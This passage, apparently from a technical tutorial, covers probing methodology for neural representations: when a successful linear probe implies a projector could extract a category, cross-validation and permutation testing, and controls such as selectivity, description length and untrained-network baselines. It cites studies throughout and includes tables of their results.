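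- The projector may normalise its input. Suppose the vectors are $(1,-1)$ for one category and $(2,-2)$ for the other. A linear probe separates them with a threshold on the first component. A layer that subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation turns both vectors into $(1,-1)$, and nothing after it can tell them apart.
- The probe may be more expressive than the projector. If a two-layer probe succeeds on an XOR-like category, a linear projector with a linear readout still can't extract it.

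Linear preprocessing of the probe's input does not weaken the inference from a successful probe to what the projector could extract. Liao and colleagues, for instance, reduced their vectors to 50 principal components before applying logistic regression. A weighted sum of those principal components is still a weighted sum of the original vector's components.

The readout can also be the obstacle, because the derivation allows any $u$, whereas a frozen language model is a single fixed readout. If the model never learned a rare orchid's name, it may be unable to name the orchid even if the projector's output separates that orchid perfectly from all others.

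### A projector that could keep the category but doesn't

A small example shows the difference between what the projector could extract and what it does extract. Suppose a representation has three independent coordinates with mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 0.25. The third coordinate is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the category. A linear probe with weights $(0,0,1)$ is right 100% of the time.

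Suppose the projector has two output components and keeps the two directions with the highest variance:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The projector retains 13 of the 13.25 units of variance, or 98%. But a probe on its output scores 50%, as would any other classifier, because the two remaining coordinates are independent of the category. Mutual information with the category has fallen from 1 bit to 0. A projector of the same width that kept the first and third coordinates would retain only 70% of the variance but support a perfect readout. The original probe's 100% accuracy correctly indicates that this second projector exists, but it doesn't indicate which of the two the model has.

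Developers usually train a projector by having the language model predict the text that accompanies each image and adjusting the weights to make the correct words more probable. If the captions read "a pink flower" and nothing in them depends on the species, discarding the species doesn't make the predictions worse. Training then favors using a narrow projector's limited output for other information. A successful probe on the encoder can't show whether this has happened, because the probe's score doesn't depend on the captions or the projector's training.

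### Decodable and used

The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) helps separate these claims. It uses "representation" in a stricter sense than the vector at a layer, and lists four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A successful probe supports the first condition. The argument about projectors supports a weak version of the second, that the system could exploit the information if someone retrained the projector. The conditions about robust behaviour and causal role need separate evidence.

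An early experiment showed that networks can encode properties that don't help with the task they are trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they used only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze the encoders and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to tell past from present tense, with chance at 50%.

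For one encoder, a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the words, the probe scored 82.79% after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training. Results for subject number and object number were similarly close. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since the two tense scores were only 63.07% and 63.75% when the encoders started from random ones. The control was imperfect. The automatic tense labels matched those of an existing probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense training data. But Ravichander and colleagues also found the effect with artificial strings, where they could insert a letter at random and know that the task didn't need it.

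Researchers can test whether later layers use a decodable property by removing it and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

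| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, removing the information lowered accuracy by about half a point to one point more than removing random directions did. The method removes only linearly decodable information, and Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT's middle layers do use phrase boundaries.

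Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, later showed that this procedure removes too much. In their replication, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties. More precise methods removed 12 directions for part of speech instead of 240, and word prediction fell only to 86.87% or 90.18%, so the large drops in the original study are exaggerated. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest the result for phrase boundaries, but it looks safer because even removing too much left word prediction intact.

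More recent work finds the same split in vision models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes and then copied internal vectors from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch containing a shape, but copying such patches didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The study was small, with synthetic images and 20 image pairs, but it shows that information unused by one component may be usable by another. The counting model didn't use the final-layer patches for its answer, but a projector attached to those patches could still learn to read the count from them.

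Later layers can also use a category badly. On questions about which of two objects was in front, Liao and colleagues' probe was right 77.2% of the time and the model 30.7%, well below chance. With a blank image the model's accuracy rose to 45%, so the model was evidently using something in the image, but in a way that led to wrong answers.

Such failures can be hard to repair while the weights stay fixed. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B recognised patient messages that described a medical danger. The model flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous messages, while a probe on its internal vectors reached an AUROC of 0.982. Adding a correction to those vectors as the model ran fixed at most 19 of the 79 missed cases. Part of the probe's score may come from detecting the source of the messages, since 132 of the 200 written by a physician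 were dangerous, compared with 12 of the 200 real ones. Knowing the source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83.

By contrast, retraining downstream weights almost eliminated the errors in Lee and colleagues' video task. The argument from a successful probe is about this kind of repair, in which training can change the weights of the layers that take the vectors as input.

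## Running the cross-validated test

The argument from probe to projector begins with the probe's score on held-out examples. A careless test can produce a good score even when the vectors contain no information about the category, so each part of the procedure prevents a particular cause of misleading scores.

### Why training accuracy doesn't count

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels at all. Suppose there are $N$ training vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$ with $d$ components each, and label each one $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = -1$. A probe that satisfies

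$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

gets every training example right. This is a system of $N$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns. If $N$ is at most $d+1$ and the vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as the dimensions allow), the system has a solution for every possible set of labels.

Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965. Of the $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points in general position, a linear classifier can separate

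$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

When $N \le d+1$, this equals $2^N$, the total number of labellings. When $N = 2(d+1)$, it is exactly half that total. For four points in a plane it is 14 out of 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are XOR and its reverse. A linear probe on 1,024-component CLIP vectors can fit every labelling of 1,025 images and half of all labellings of 2,050.

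A penalty on large weights may keep the training score below 100%, but the score can still be high for meaningless labels. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained probes on 100 vectors of 8,192 components each, which is well within the range where any labelling is separable.

Cross-validation splits the examples into $K$ folds. For each fold, the researcher trains a probe on the other folds and tests it on the held-out fold, so every example gets one prediction from a probe that never trained on it. With 100 examples and five folds, each probe is trained on 80 examples and tested on the remaining 20. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single example.

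### Before the first score

The researcher should choose the layer, position and pooling before seeing any results, because each combination gives a different score and the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. Diagnosing a projector leaves little to decide, since the probe should take the same vectors as the projector. Other studies leave more choices open. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the final hidden layer of 25 language models and defined their positions in advance. One position was the word or words at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, whose vectors they averaged. Another was the token just before that point, where a probe should find no sign of the error.

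If related examples are split across folds, the probe can score well by recognising test examples as relatives of ones it was trained on. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in a language model's written reasoning and used probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. One question could supply up to 15 altered versions, so they kept all versions of a question in the same fold. Scores changed by at most 2 points when they tried ungrouped folds, so leakage was a small problem in their data, but it can be much larger in other data. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warns that when one person's brain scans appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier may be identifying the person. With images, a group might be photographs of the same plant, crops of one picture or frames of one video.

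Ungrouped folds can also push scores down. Suppose the data consist of matched pairs, such as a sentence and a copy with one grammatical error. If a split puts one member of a pair in training and the other in the test fold, the training example closest to the test item has the opposite label.

Folds should also be stratified, meaning each has about the same mix of categories as the whole dataset. Otherwise a small fold may contain no examples of a rare category, and the probe's training set will have a different mix from its test set.

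### Inside the training folds

Most researchers process the vectors before they train a probe. They may rescale each dimension or, like Jia and Mu, use principal components to reduce 10,752 numbers per example to 128. They should compute the averages, scales and principal components from the training folds only, then apply them unchanged to the test fold. Otherwise the test examples influence the features on which the probe is tested.

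Processing the whole dataset before splitting it into folds matters more when the processing uses the labels. Li and Kim centred all their vectors before they trained any probes. Centring ignores the labels, and most of their datasets had 2,000 sentences, so it probably made little difference. Picking the components that correlate best with the labels can inflate accuracy far more. Among 8,192 components of pure noise, the best one will typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with 100 balanced labels. A threshold on that component would classify about 65% of the examples correctly, even in the held-out folds, because those examples were also used to select it.

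The strength of the penalty on large weights should also be chosen using only the training examples. A researcher who tries ten strengths and reports the one with the best cross-validated score has tuned the probe to the test examples. Nested cross-validation prevents this by comparing the strengths in a second, inner round of cross-validation within the 80 training examples. The researcher then retrains the probe on all 80 with the best strength and tests it on the remaining 20. The five outer folds may use different strengths, which is fine because the score evaluates the whole procedure, not one particular probe.

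### Scoring

Plain accuracy rewards a probe for guessing the most common category. In Jalal-Kamali's data, 42 examples had one label and 58 the other, so always guessing the more common label would be right 58% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* is the share of correct predictions within each category, averaged over the categories. The constant guess gets all of one category right and none of the other, so it scores 50%. AUROC also has a chance level of 50% regardless of how common each category is, and it doesn't depend on the probe's threshold.

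Either measure can miss a weak signal. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) report in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that accuracy can be an underpowered way to detect a difference between two populations. This matters mainly when a probe fails to detect the category.

### Shuffling the labels

The score then needs a null distribution to compare it with. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, so that any remaining link between vectors and labels is accidental, and reruns everything from the fitting of the scales to the choice of penalty. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the scores that the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. If $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is how many of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

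$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Each shuffled run needs its own search for the penalty. A penalty chosen once, with the real labels, is tuned only to them, so reusing it for the shuffled runs tends to make the null scores too low. Rerunning everything is practical because the vectors are already on disk. With five outer folds, five inner folds and ten candidate penalties, one run takes 255 fits of logistic regression, and 200 shuffles take 51,000.

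The shuffle should also keep groups intact. If all photographs of a plant have the same label, the shuffle should move labels between plants. Moving them between individual photographs would usually make the null distribution too narrow.

Ojala and Garriga (2010) study this test in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, along with a second test that keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately within each category. The second test shows whether the classifier relies on combinations of features. In the XOR case, shuffling $r_1$ among the "yes" examples without moving $r_2$ would destroy the rule that their signs match, so a classifier that had learned the rule would fail. The first test is the relevant one for determining whether a category is present, but it cannot distinguish the category from a cue that accompanies it, because shuffling the labels breaks their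 link to both.

### Fifty-nine out of a hundred

In one simple case there is a formula for the null distribution. Suppose a single, already trained probe predicts $n$ independent test items from $c$ equally common categories. If it is guessing, the probability of at least $z$ correct answers is

$$P(z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{c-1}{c}\right)^{n-i}$$

With 100 items and two equally likely categories, a guessing probe gets 58 or more right 6.7% of the time, and 59 or more 4.4% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 59 correct answers. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, use this calculation to produce a look-up table for researchers who classify brain signals. Their entry for this case is 58%, which the probe's accuracy must exceed to be significant.

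| Test items | Correct answers needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

Combrisson and Jerbi trained standard classifiers on random numbers and, with small samples, got cross-validated accuracies of 70% and higher. They wrote for readers who treated any accuracy above 50% as a success.

### Why cross-validated scores are less certain than they look

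The formula assumes that predictions are independent and have the same probability of being correct, but cross-validated predictions are not independent. The same probe classifies all 20 examples in a fold, so a probe that happens to fit poorly gets many of them wrong. With five folds, any two probes also share 60 of their 80 training examples, and the test examples for one probe are training examples for all the others.

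Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance of the average error. With $n$ examples in folds of size $m$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single test error, $\omega$ is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. The binomial formula includes only the first term. With 100 examples in five folds, the weights on the three terms are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, so even small covariances matter. If the true accuracy is 75% and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises from 4.3 to 6.1 percentage points.

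No formula can estimate the extra terms from the errors without bias for every kind of data. The only useful quantities are the average squared error, the average product of two errors in the same fold and the average product of two errors in different folds. Their expected values are $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, $\omega + \mu^2$ and $\gamma + \mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the expected error. To match the variance, an estimator has to weight them by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to one. But the weights would have to add up to zero to cancel the unknown $\mu^2$. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating the cross-validation with new splits doesn't help, since every split reuses the same examples.

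To measure how large the errors are, Varoquaux simulated two overlapping categories, tuned so that a linear classifier would be about 75% accurate. He compared each cross-validated score with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new examples, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table compares the 5th-to-95th percentile range of the actual errors with the range that a standard formula estimates from the spread between folds.

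| Examples | Leave-one-out: from the folds | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: from the folds | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The random splits held out 20% of the examples each time. They gave slightly better estimates than leave-one-out but much worse error bars. The error bars were about a quarter of the correct width because the formula treats 50 overlapping splits as 50 independent measurements. A paper that reports "80% ± 2" from repeated splits of 100 examples may well be 8 points off.

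These errors come mainly from the small test set, not from overlapping probes, because a hundred items are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which learned nothing from the sample, the cross-validated scores missed the true accuracy by about as much. More careful cross-validation can make the error bars accurate, but making them much smaller requires more examples.

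Li and Kim's significance test has the same weakness. For each setup, they trained 100 probes on random subsets of the sentences and 100 more with shuffled labels, then compared the two sets of accuracies with a t-test. Within a single dataset, each probe trained on 1,600 of 2,000 sentences, so two probes would share about 1,280 of them on average. A t-test that treats the runs as independent can reach almost any level of significance with enough runs. Li and Kim also required the average accuracy to beat the shuffled average by at least 5 points. They based this margin on the token before the error, where the differences ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points. The margin probably protects their results better than the t-test does.

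### Scores below chance

Cross-validated probes sometimes score well under 50%, as if they had learned the category backwards. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) describe such scores as a property of linear classifiers when samples are small and effects are weak.

Leave-one-out folds can push a probe's accuracy below chance. Suppose there are 50 examples of each category and the vectors contain no information about the category. When the held-out example belongs to category A, the training set has 49 examples of A and 50 of B, so the probe predicts B, the more common category. The reverse happens when the held-out example belongs to B, so the probe is wrong every time and scores 0%. Stratified folds prevent this because they remove equal numbers from both categories.

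The other mechanism can occur even with stratified folds. For instance, category A might have two one-component examples, at 1 and −1, and category B two more at the same values. If the first fold contains A's 1 and B's −1, and the second contains A's −1 and B's 1, a probe trained on the second fold learns that A is the lower category and misclassifies both examples in the first. The probe trained on the first fold makes the opposite mistake, so the overall accuracy is again 0%. This happens because when the difference between the categories is higher in the test fold than in the whole sample, it is lower in the remaining examples, and vice versa.

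Lucky samples offset unlucky ones like this. According to course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, cross-validated accuracies have the right average under chance, but their variance differs from that of the binomial distribution. A score of 35% is therefore no evidence that the category is encoded in reverse, and it does not justify flipping the probe's answers to report 65%. Running the test on shuffled labels with the same folds shows how far scores stray from chance in both directions.

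### A hundred prompts and 8,192 dimensions

Jalal-Kamali's study follows most of this procedure. It gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, 100 short requests, such as to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The model gave a substantive answer to 58 and asked for clarification or otherwise failed to engage with the other 42. A panel of other language models labeled the responses by majority vote. The probe had to predict which kind of response would follow from the model's vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

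The probe was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Jalal-Kamali used five stratified folds, chose the penalty by inner cross-validation, measured balanced accuracy, and shuffled the labels 200 times at every fourth layer. Each request was a separate item, so there were no obvious groups to keep together in the same fold.

Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. Accuracy was above the null distribution at every layer from 4 onward. From layer 16 onward, it was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives the minimum possible p-value of 0.005.

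Layer 0 failed the test with a score of 0.63. If that score had been 63 correct answers out of 100 independent, balanced items, it would have passed the binomial test with a p-value of about 0.006. The comparison is rough because the categories were not quite equal in size, but it illustrates how much wider the null distribution of a cross-validated score can be than the binomial distribution.

With only 100 prompts, the peak could be off by nearly 10 points in either direction, according to Varoquaux's figures. The difference between 0.83 and 0.87 along the plateau therefore means little, but the rise from the earliest layers is probably real. As a further check for a signal, Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into halves and computed the difference between the two category means in each half. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean the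 same direction and 0 unrelated ones). Noise is unlikely to produce that much similarity.

The study also trained a probe on the vectors of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses, and the probe reached 0.72. Some of the signal evidently comes from how ambiguous the prompts are, which label shuffling would not have revealed.

### Searching across layers

Testing every fourth layer from 0 to 76 means 20 tests. If the layers were independent and contained no signal, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level. For the 42 layers in Jia and Mu's model, the chance would be 88%. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the true figures are lower, but still far above 5%.

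Varoquaux shows that trying many versions of an analysis and reporting only the best can produce a high score on a small dataset with no signal. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session so that the scans should no longer predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best variant reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%.

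The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 layers, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. Jalal-Kamali reports no correction across layers, and no result could have met this threshold, because the smallest p-value 200 shuffles can give is about 0.005. Reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 shuffles.

A better correction compares the best layer's real score with a null distribution of best scores. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the *same* shuffled labels to every layer and records only the highest score. If the real best score exceeds all 200 of these, the p-value for the whole search is 0.005. Unlike Bonferroni's, this correction accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers. Jalal-Kamali's main result would very likely remain significant under it, because 16 of the 20 layers scored higher with the real labels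 than with any of their shuffles.

The correction makes the p-value valid, but the best layer's score still somewhat overestimates its accuracy. Choosing the layer in the inner cross-validation, along with the penalty, avoids this, as does measuring the chosen layer on examples set aside from the start. The overestimate shrinks as the dataset grows. Jia and Mu report the best of 42 layers for each of their tasks, but they trained and tested on 2,000 examples. Their best probe for detecting that the model had ignored the planted error was right 79.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than always guessing the more common answer. Choosing the best layer might account for one or two of those points.

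### Thirty-seven emeralds

Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) worked with much less data in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*. They had 37 photographs of emeralds, which a certified gemologist had graded by visible flaws: 21 "eye-clean", nine moderately included and seven heavily included. They tested which of four frozen image encoders best separated the grades. All four had the same architecture and produced 768-component vectors, but their developers had trained them in different ways. As a control, Hackett and colleagues generated random vectors of the same size.

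Because there were so few images, they used leave-one-out folds, training each probe on 36 images. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each combination of encoder and probe. Their main score was AUROC averaged over the three grades. The table gives their results for logistic regression and for XGBoost, a non-linear method that combines many small decision trees.

| Vectors | Logistic accuracy | Logistic AUROC | p | XGBoost AUROC | p |
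|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (trained on labelled images) | 59.5% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.121 |
| SigLIP2 (trained to match images and text) | 48.6% | 0.735 | 0.011 | 0.706 | 0.021 |
| MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 48.6% | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.713 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 (trained without labels or text) | 43.2% | 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.470 | 0.439 |
| Random numbers | 56.8% | 0.474 | – | 0.689 | – |

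Logistic regression on random vectors reached 56.8% accuracy, higher than three of the four encoders. Labeling every stone eye-clean would give the same accuracy. AUROC correctly ranks the random vectors last.

XGBoost, however, scored 0.689 on the random vectors, higher than on the supervised encoder's vectors and nearly as high as on MAE's. Hackett and colleagues conclude that MAE's vectors contain information about the grade that linear probes can't easily reach, though they advise caution about the XGBoost score. Even more caution seems right, because while one lucky score among several probes on random vectors isn't very surprising, with 37 images MAE's 0.713 could also be luck.

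Hackett and colleagues also ran 20 significance tests, using four kinds of probe on each of the four encoders and on a set of handcrafted image features, and describe no correction for multiple testing. Bonferroni's threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025, and their smallest p-value is 0.003, so none passes. However, they named the linear probes as their primary measure, which leaves ten tests. Holm's method, a less strict version of Bonferroni's, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on until one fails. Both linear results for the supervised encoder pass (0.003 and 0.005), but SigLIP2's 0.011 fails. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the supervised encoder's vectors separate the grades, but weak evidence for the ranking of the other three encoders.

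## When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

If a probe scores higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, there is some association between the vectors and the labels, but shuffling doesn't show what that association depends on. If someone had photographed the emeralds with many inclusions under a warmer lamp than the others, a probe could grade the stones by their lighting and still score higher than it would with any of the shuffled labels.

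A high score can mislead in several ways, each of which needs its own control. The probe may have memorised the answers, a probe on an untrained network might have scored almost as well, another variable may determine the label, or the pattern may hold only in the training datasets.

### A probe that learns the task itself

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words take the same tag nearly every time they appear. A probe that can identify the word from its vector can therefore memorize each word's usual tag from the training labels and predict most tags correctly, even if the vectors contain no grammatical information.

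Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate probes can be with such tables. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word. If "river" was assigned the adjective tag, it was tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

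Testing a probe on control tags is different from shuffling labels between examples. After a shuffle, nothing the probe learns in training helps it on held-out examples. Control tags stay the same for each word, so a probe can learn them from some sentences and score far above chance on others.

Hewitt and Liang used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. Their training set had almost 40,000 sentences and 45 possible tags.

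| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large one raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, left the large probe's selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

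The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that the same linear probe got 65.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's second layer, 71.2% on its first, and 75.7% on the output of an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Random tags are assigned by word, so they are easier to learn when a word's identity is easier to read from the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, would rank it worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

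Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning the task and encoding it. A narrower argument is enough for a projector. If the projector has two layers and as many hidden units as the probe, it can build the same tables. A probe that reached 97% by memorising therefore still shows that some setting of the projector's weights can reach 97%. Low selectivity is a real objection when the probe is more capable than the projector, for example when a probe with 1,000 hidden units stands in for a linear projector.

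A probe can memorise labels only for words that occur in its training data. Hewitt and Liang point out that the best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. A researcher can therefore remove the advantage of memorising by keeping all occurrences of a word in the same fold.

### How many bits the labels cost

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for this difference. They imagine two people who both have the vectors. Only one has the labels, and that person wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible.

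In the simpler of their two versions, the *online code*, the two people agree in advance on a probe design and a training procedure. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any help from the vectors. Both people then train the same probe on that block. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits the sender needs for it. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

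$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $t_i$ is the number of labels the receiver has after $i$ blocks. The last term contains the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns to the next block's true labels $y$, given their vectors $h$.

Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the first probe's penalty on the second block averages 0.5 bits per label, and the second probe's penalty on the third block averages 0.2, those blocks take 150 and 120 bits, for a total of 370. For a category that is harder to learn, the first probe's average might be 0.9 bits and the second's still 0.2. The total is then 490 bits, although the final probes are equally good.

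Voita and Titov tested this on the random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

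On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's random tag is the same in every sentence, but its real tag can depend on the sentence, which these vectors don't reflect. The code was still much shorter for the real tags. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on the word vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags.

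Their other version also penalizes the probe's weights and prunes units that don't help enough to offset their penalty. On the word vectors, pruning left 33 and 49 units in the last two layers of the probe for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Code length is weak evidence about whether a suitable projector setting exists, since a probe can have a long code and still end up accurate. It is better evidence about whether training would find that setting from a limited number of captions. Hewitt and colleagues see code length as a complement to usable information, which doesn't account for how many examples a reader needs. They add that measuring code length still requires choosing a reader family.

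### An untrained encoder does nearly as well

Even a network with random weights can preserve a category in its input or make it easier to detect. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder to find out how much of the probe's score comes from the encoder's training.

In *Sparse Methods for Vector Embeddings of TPC Data*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes on trained and random networks, using data from a detector that records the tracks of charged particles in a gas. They trained a network to tell protons from alpha particles, froze it, and gave a probe the finer task of distinguishing protons of two energies and alpha particles of one. The probe's accuracy was 0.97 on the trained network and 0.85 on the same network with random weights. Always guessing the most common class scored 0.33. On data from a very different detector, where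 the task was to sort events by number of tracks, accuracy was 0.74 with the trained network, 0.58 with random weights, and 0.48 for always guessing the most common class.

Anyone who compared 0.97 only with 0.33 would credit training with far too much. Most of that gap was already there with random weights.

*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much the same group, added a second network design. The original design, ResNet, combines neighbouring points of a track through several layers. The new one, PointNet, processes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all points. The table gives linear probe results on two of the tasks, after the encoder had trained on a simpler task from the same detector.

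| Task | Design | Most common class | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle type and energy, magnesium-20 | ResNet | 54.28% | 91.09% | 97.82% |
| | PointNet | 54.28% | 99.79% | 99.99% |
| Three or four tracks, boron-10 | ResNet | 51.74% | 52.05% | 62.67% |
| | PointNet | 51.74% | 87.23% | 89.85% |

The untrained PointNet could score almost perfectly because the magnesium labels were a fairly simple function of its input. The researchers had assigned the labels from each particle's range and energy, which they calculated from the detector signals, so the network only had to preserve that information.

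Wheeler and colleagues report that, in all 16 comparisons with a linear probe, the score rose more between a constant guess and a network with random weights than between random weights and a trained network. They used macro-F1, a score averaged over the classes, which heavily penalizes a constant guess. On the boron task, the constant guess has a macro-F1 of 0.34 and the untrained ResNet has 0.51, about what coin flips would get. The untrained ResNet's accuracy on that task was almost no better than the constant guess's. Measured by accuracy, the first gain was still the larger one in 14 of the 16 comparisons, which strongly supports their view that the design of the network matters a great deal.

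Equal scores don't prove that training added nothing. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from the untrained network. But the probe was about ten points more accurate at learning random tags from the untrained network, so it probably relied more on word identity there and more on grammar in ELMo. Voita and Titov found a larger difference in code length than in accuracy. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, first-layer part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

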